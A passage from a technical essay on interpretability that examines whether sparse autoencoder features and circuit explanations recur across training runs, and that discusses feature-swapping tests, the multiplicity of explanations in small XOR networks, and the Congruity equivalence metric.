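This evidence is weaker than the four-dimensional example may suggest. The effective number of dimensions, which counts how many directions a set of features spreads over, is about 500 of 768 for the unstable features. A random subspace of 500 dimensions would account for 65 percent of any other run. The overlap would be even higher if both runs followed the uneven spread of the activations.

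The researchers also tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25 percent of the time. Crowding features into a plane is therefore enough to make them unstable.

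Rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation, though. If each run had placed 20 random directions in that plane, nearly all of them would have had a neighbor within 46 degrees in any other run, close enough to pass the usual cutoff. So either many learned features pointed partly out of the plane, or the runs placed very few features in it.

The artificial case also counts against calling the different dictionaries equally valid, because it had one correct set of features and every run missed part of it. The researchers partly recovered the missing 20 features by taking activations on which a single unstable feature fired, subtracting the stable features' contributions, and sorting the remainders into 20 clusters. This required knowing how many true features to look for, which nobody knows for a language model. But the partial recovery shows that runs can disagree within a shared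 space even though the data contain a better answer than either run found.

Other results support trusting features that recur across runs. The researchers pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 most reproducible ones. After brief tuning, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, and its automatic labels scored higher on average (0.850 versus 0.818). SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable features, so recurrence also depends on what the network has learned. However, tuning moved some of the pooled features toward less reproducible directions, which suggests those directions help with reconstruction.

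Recurrence also depends on the method. With about the same number of features active per token, 9.8 percent of features were unstable in TopK SAEs but only 0.3 percent in SAEs that penalize the size of the coefficients. The penalized SAEs explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for TopK SAEs. A researcher could therefore make nearly every feature reproducible by accepting a worse reconstruction. More training would not achieve this in TopK SAEs, where the unstable share leveled off at about 8 percent by 10 billion tokens.

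### Equal performance without equal features

Two dictionaries that work equally well may not describe the same structure. The SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million tokens shared only a minority of features with the reference, but performed nearly as well on several tests besides reconstruction, including one of how well a single feature can detect a known concept. Label scores were sometimes higher with less data.

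Their theory describes when more data should lead two training runs to the same features. The runs must have the same training objective, each must have enough data to estimate it, and training must get close to the best solution. The best solution must also be unique, apart from the order of the features. The circle violates the last condition because every rotation of the three features does equally well, no matter how much data there is.

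In the experiments, matching kept improving with more data. For example, the share of strict matches in a standard SAE rose from 28 percent at 5 million tokens to 47 percent at 50 million. If many dictionaries were exactly tied, we would not expect independent runs to approach the same one. But these runs probably shared a seed, so they could have approached the same dictionary because they started from the same point.

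### Swapping features between dictionaries

A more direct test is to use one dictionary's feature in place of the other's, as Li did when removing features from vision models. In one control, Li copied an SAE, keeping its decoder directions but shuffling the encoder's rows, so each direction responded to another feature's inputs. Every pair of original and copied features still had a decoder cosine of 1, but none passed the test.

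Dictionaries that span the same space can also fail this test. An axis and a Hadamard column from the earlier example have a cosine of 0.5. If activations are spread evenly in all directions and coefficients can be negative, the correlation between their coefficients is also 0.5. By Li's formula, removing one in place of the other then gives an error of $1 + 1 - 2(0.5)(0.5) = 1.5$ at that layer. Removing nothing would give an error of 1, and a pass requires 0.25 or less.

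Combining features doesn't solve the problem, because even the best fixed weighting of what the four columns contribute leaves an error of 0.75. But removing all four axes has exactly the same effect as removing all four columns. The two dictionaries are therefore interchangeable for deleting an entire concept, but not for editing a single feature.

Li's study includes replacements built from several features, either up to eight chosen one at a time or a weighted sum of all of them. These replacements can match a feature that a second run has split into pieces, but they can still fail when the second run has rotated the features, as the example shows. A test of shared structure therefore also has to remove whole groups of features.

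Better matching may raise the pass rate. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) represent each feature by the activations on which it fires most strongly, giving more weight to those where it fires harder. The distance between two features is the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set into the other. Two features can therefore be close even if they fire on different tokens, as long as those tokens have similar activations. Cao and colleagues developed this method to match features across layers, where it outperformed matching by decoder direction. According to Li, they also checked matches by replacing one feature with the other.

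### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Explanations of a whole computation can differ too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list the possible explanations.

They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that produce the right output on their own, and found 85 perfect ones. For each circuit, they listed the ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron that fit the neuron's activity. Each circuit had 535.8 such assignments on average, for a total of 45,543. They then started from two possible algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry out the steps. To test a location, they changed an internal value in both the algorithm and the network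 and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 locations with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

These numbers depend partly on what counts as a separate explanation, since the same algorithm in two locations counts twice. The number of explanations also fell as networks learned more tasks, up to four, so a language model might allow fewer explanations of any one behavior. Nobody can list all the explanations in a model that large. Still, a network that was larger than those small ones and distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

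The XOR explanations differ more deeply than the two dictionaries do, because two assignments of logic gates can conflict about what the same neuron computes. With the dictionaries, a fixed formula converts axis coefficients into Hadamard coefficients without losing information. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. They accept that several explanations may be fine for someone who wants only to predict or control a network, but they suggest stricter tests for someone who wants to know which mechanism it uses. These tests would account for the whole network, including the parts an explanation leaves out.

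### Comparing what could implement each explanation

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) respond to this result with another definition of agreement. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. A similar idea works for labels. The labels "plural nouns" and "words ending in -s" are not equivalent, even if they agree on most text, because a feature that fires on "children" but not on "bus" could fit the first label but not the second.

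Nobody can check every possible network, so they estimate equivalence by sampling. Their procedure, called Congruity, doesn't require knowing what either interpretation is:

1. Take two networks and make variants of each by changing components that don't affect its behavior on the task.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's, in both directions.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.
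4. Repeat this many times, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the fractions of trials in which the first and second networks are closer to their own variants.

The score is

$$1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$$

If the interpretations are equivalent, a network should be closer to its own variant about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

The formula can hide a difference because it adds the two fractions. Suppose one network's variants are tightly clustered in the middle of the other's widely scattered variants. The first network will nearly always be closer to its own variant, and the second will nearly always be closer to the first network than to its own variant. Then $p_1$ is about 1 and $p_2$ is about 0, so the score is close to 1 even though the two sets of variants are different. Reporting both fractions would reveal the difference.

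Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks with known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that use counting to find duplicates, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. The method can therefore distinguish networks that produce nearly the same answers with different algorithms, and can also measure partial similarity.

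Sun and Toneva tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share another. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. But two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why.

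The scores are hard to compare between experiments. In a third test, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48, slightly higher than among the four sorting solutions, although predicting text involves much more than grammar. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, as they expected. A difference between two scores from the same experiment is therefore more informative than either score alone.

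Congruity also compares explanations of whole tasks, not labels on single features. Researchers can't use it to choose between two dictionaries of the same network, because they would be comparing the network with itself. The results depend on which changes the researcher considers irrelevant to the task. If those changes are too small, the variants will be nearly identical and even equivalent interpretations may look different.

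### How to tell the positions apart

The most useful experiment would take the features that don't recur across two runs, group those within each run that fire together or in place of one another, and pair the groups across runs by the spaces they span. If the runs describe one structure in different ways, removing either group in a pair should change the network's output in the same way. If the paired groups did no better on this test than groups of random directions with the same spread as the activations, the features would more likely be products of the method.

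To decide whether to trust only recurring features, a researcher should compare stable and unstable features that fire equally often and equally strongly, because stable features fire more often overall. Recurrence would be a useful sign of quality if the stable features still had larger effects and more accurate labels, but if those differences disappeared, it would mostly show that a feature fires often. Checking whether the same features recur in different types of SAE would also help, since changing only the seed leaves the training rule the same.

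Interpretations can agree almost perfectly because they share an error. In the pet example from Peng and colleagues, every run with room for two features could learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". Matched features would then have a cosine of 1 across runs, but at most 0.71 with any direction the network uses. Absorption can also produce a shared error, if independent runs all learn a "starts with s" feature that doesn't fire on "short".

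Labelers can also share errors. If both see only a feature's strongest examples, both may write a label that is too narrow. Adding seeds or more labelers of the same kind would not expose the mistake. A researcher is more likely to find it by changing something the interpretations share, such as the sparsity rule or dictionary size, or by showing one labeler the weaker examples.
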